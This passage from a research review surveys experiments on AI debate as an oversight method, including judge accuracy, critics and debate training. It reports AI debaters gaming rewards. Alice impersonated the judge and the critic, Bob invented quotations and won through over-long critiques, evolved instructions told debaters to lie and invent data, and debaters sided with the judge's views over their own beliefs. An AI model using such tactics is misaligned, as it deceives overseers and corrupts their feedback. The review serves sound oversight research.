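Most early experiments measured judge accuracy. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with debate, and better still when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate.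 But the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the story too, which suggests that debate had helped partly because the debaters found evidence for the judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. A strong model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

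The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. The last two columns of the table show how often judges had checked the answer themselves when they reached the right verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
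|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the last two rows, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges also tended to summarize its opinion instead of checking it. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is a more serious error in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for being wrong.

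With only five pairings, there is a one in ten chance that the three that benefited would be the three where the critic had the largest advantage, even if that advantage had no bearing on the result. The gain for the larger Qwen model also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics task, instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The original five pairings cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

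Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique. These judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they largely adopted its opinion. That helps as long as the critic is sincere, and nobody had trained this critic to win.

### Honest debaters against dishonest ones

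Debate experiments on questions with known answers usually treat the debater assigned the wrong answer as the liar, whatever it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions several times, including in reworded versions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

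In whole debates, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. This supports the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when the researchers had GPT-5 compare single arguments by the same model, it rated those *against* the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The advantage in whole debates may also have a simpler cause. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, so its own opinions seem to have mattered a great deal. If language models tend to share opinions, the side a debater believes is often the side the judge already favours. When told that the judge was a person with opposing views, the debaters often chose to argue for the judge's side instead of the one they believed.

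Carro and colleagues report persuasiveness as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, so an honest side with that lead would still lose 36% of debates. A difference in skill can also outweigh such a lead. OpenAI's o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash overall, so if honesty added 100 points, a dishonest o3 would beat an honest Gemini about 64% of the time.

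An average advantage gives even less protection in training, because a model can learn when to lie. Suppose honest debaters win 90% of debates on half of all questions and 30% on the other half. A model that initially lies 10% of the time trains with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, and its reward is its chance of winning against a debater on the other side. By the formula given earlier, it almost stops lying on the first half of the questions but lies 86% of the time on the second. Overall, its rate of lying rises from 10% to 43%, even though honest debaters win 60% of debates on average.

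Dishonest tactics can also improve when debaters are selected for winning. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved written instructions for debaters over 20 generations, keeping those that won most often. Each debater had to defend both the right and the wrong answer. The instructions were grouped by style. In the run they describe, instructions based on rational argument led most of the time, but those in the "deception" group overtook them in the last two generations. The original deception instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data", and later versions told debaters to claim unmatched expertise and overwhelming support.

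In another run, which used a small model and only 10 questions, instructions that won more debates also made judges more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. The run measured judges' accuracy when both sides used the same instructions, so accuracy can rise on average even if some of the winning tactics are dishonest.

### Training Alice against Bob

The most direct test of debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The same model played two roles:

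1. Alice solves the problem and shows her solution.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The judge never changed during training. On its own it solved about 67% of the problems, slightly more than Alice did before training, but Alice soon overtook it. The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the right answers. Apart from that last comparison, they used the right answers only to measure progress.

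They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 6 of the wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.69. If Alice becomes more convincing without getting more problems right, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.96, while the coefficient would fall to 0.20.

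The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising as the judge became less reliable, and accuracy on problems held out from training peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | held |
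| Right answers | 77.3% | held |

At the peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. The gain is only 2 percentage points, measured across three baseline runs and four debate runs. Avoiding the later fall matters more in practice, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop.

In the baseline, Alice learned to earn reward from the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge or as Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

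However, Bob did not become honest. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his critiques identified real gaps, while others quibbled over wording. In a separate experiment with a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the truth, because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. But letting Bob argue this way worked only because the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, Bob learned to fool the judge with long critiques and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

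With the weaker judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique helped. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, probably because their critic had not learned to mislead, and a reply is more useful when the critique may be misleading.

### Did training approach an equilibrium?

If both players improve at the same pace, the win rate can stay steady while they are still learning. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the run apart. Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, while Bob clearly improved only for the first 25%. After the 40% mark, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycling between strategies that Irving and colleagues had feared.

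Training therefore stabilized, but the experiment does not show that it approached an equilibrium. These matches compare each player only with its own recent versions, not with strategies that training never tried. A stronger test, suggested by Buhl and colleagues, would be to hold one player fixed while training the other further.

There are also signs that better strategies existed. When the researchers trained Bob separately with access to the right answers, he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The word limit is a clearer sign, because longer critiques won nearly every debate. The settled state was therefore reached under rules that forbid the best strategy known for Bob.

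Even if the players came much closer to their best play, it would be hard to confirm. The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers a different protocol, but it gives an idea of the precision required. In the mildest case calculated earlier, both players had to be within 0.0006 points of their best scores. If each debate ends in a win or a loss, measuring one strategy's average score that precisely could take about 2.7 million debates.

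### Other attempts at training

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller open models. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

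A model can improve under a judge that is getting worse because training depends on how the judge ranks solutions. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is mistaken about most of the correct ones, but a correct solution still earns four times the reward of a wrong one on average. Judge accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of training. The result comes from a single training run per method, and Wells and colleagues say they would rather have measured honesty but found it harder to define.

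Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* imitated training by selecting the most successful of many sampled solutions and critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the strongest critiques did not help significantly more. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

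The methods may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis used only 28 questions, and selecting among samples can't produce a trick that a model learns gradually and then applies to every problem, like Alice's impersonations. If an untrained critic is enough, the benefit comes mainly from having a second opinion rather than from the equilibrium in the theorems.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into something models can learn. Their evidence is weak, because the main run updated the prover at most 20 times, and in the sample debate they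 print, the prover breaks a claim into barely related pieces. The prover had not learned to play, so we can infer little about where capable players would end up.

### Correct answers, honest answers and hidden flaws

Nearly all the training experiments use tasks with checkable answers, since researchers need the answers to measure success. Debate is meant for tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive.

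These experiments also measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are honest. If Alice guesses the right answer and invents a derivation, she counts as a success. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing dishonesty when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily unlearn an instruction that lowers its score, whereas a model that had learned to deceive for its own reasons might lie only when it expected not to be caught.

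These experiments also do not test obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge could solve most of the problems without help, and a critique of 100 words was often enough to expose an error. Guan and Hou kept their debates short and did not measure obfuscation. A direct test would need flaws that the researchers know about and the debaters cannot find. The earlier example of factors could supply them. One debater would claim, for each range of smaller numbers, that it contains no factor of some very large number. If the researchers had made that number by multiplying two secret primes, they would know which claims were false, but neither debater could work it out.
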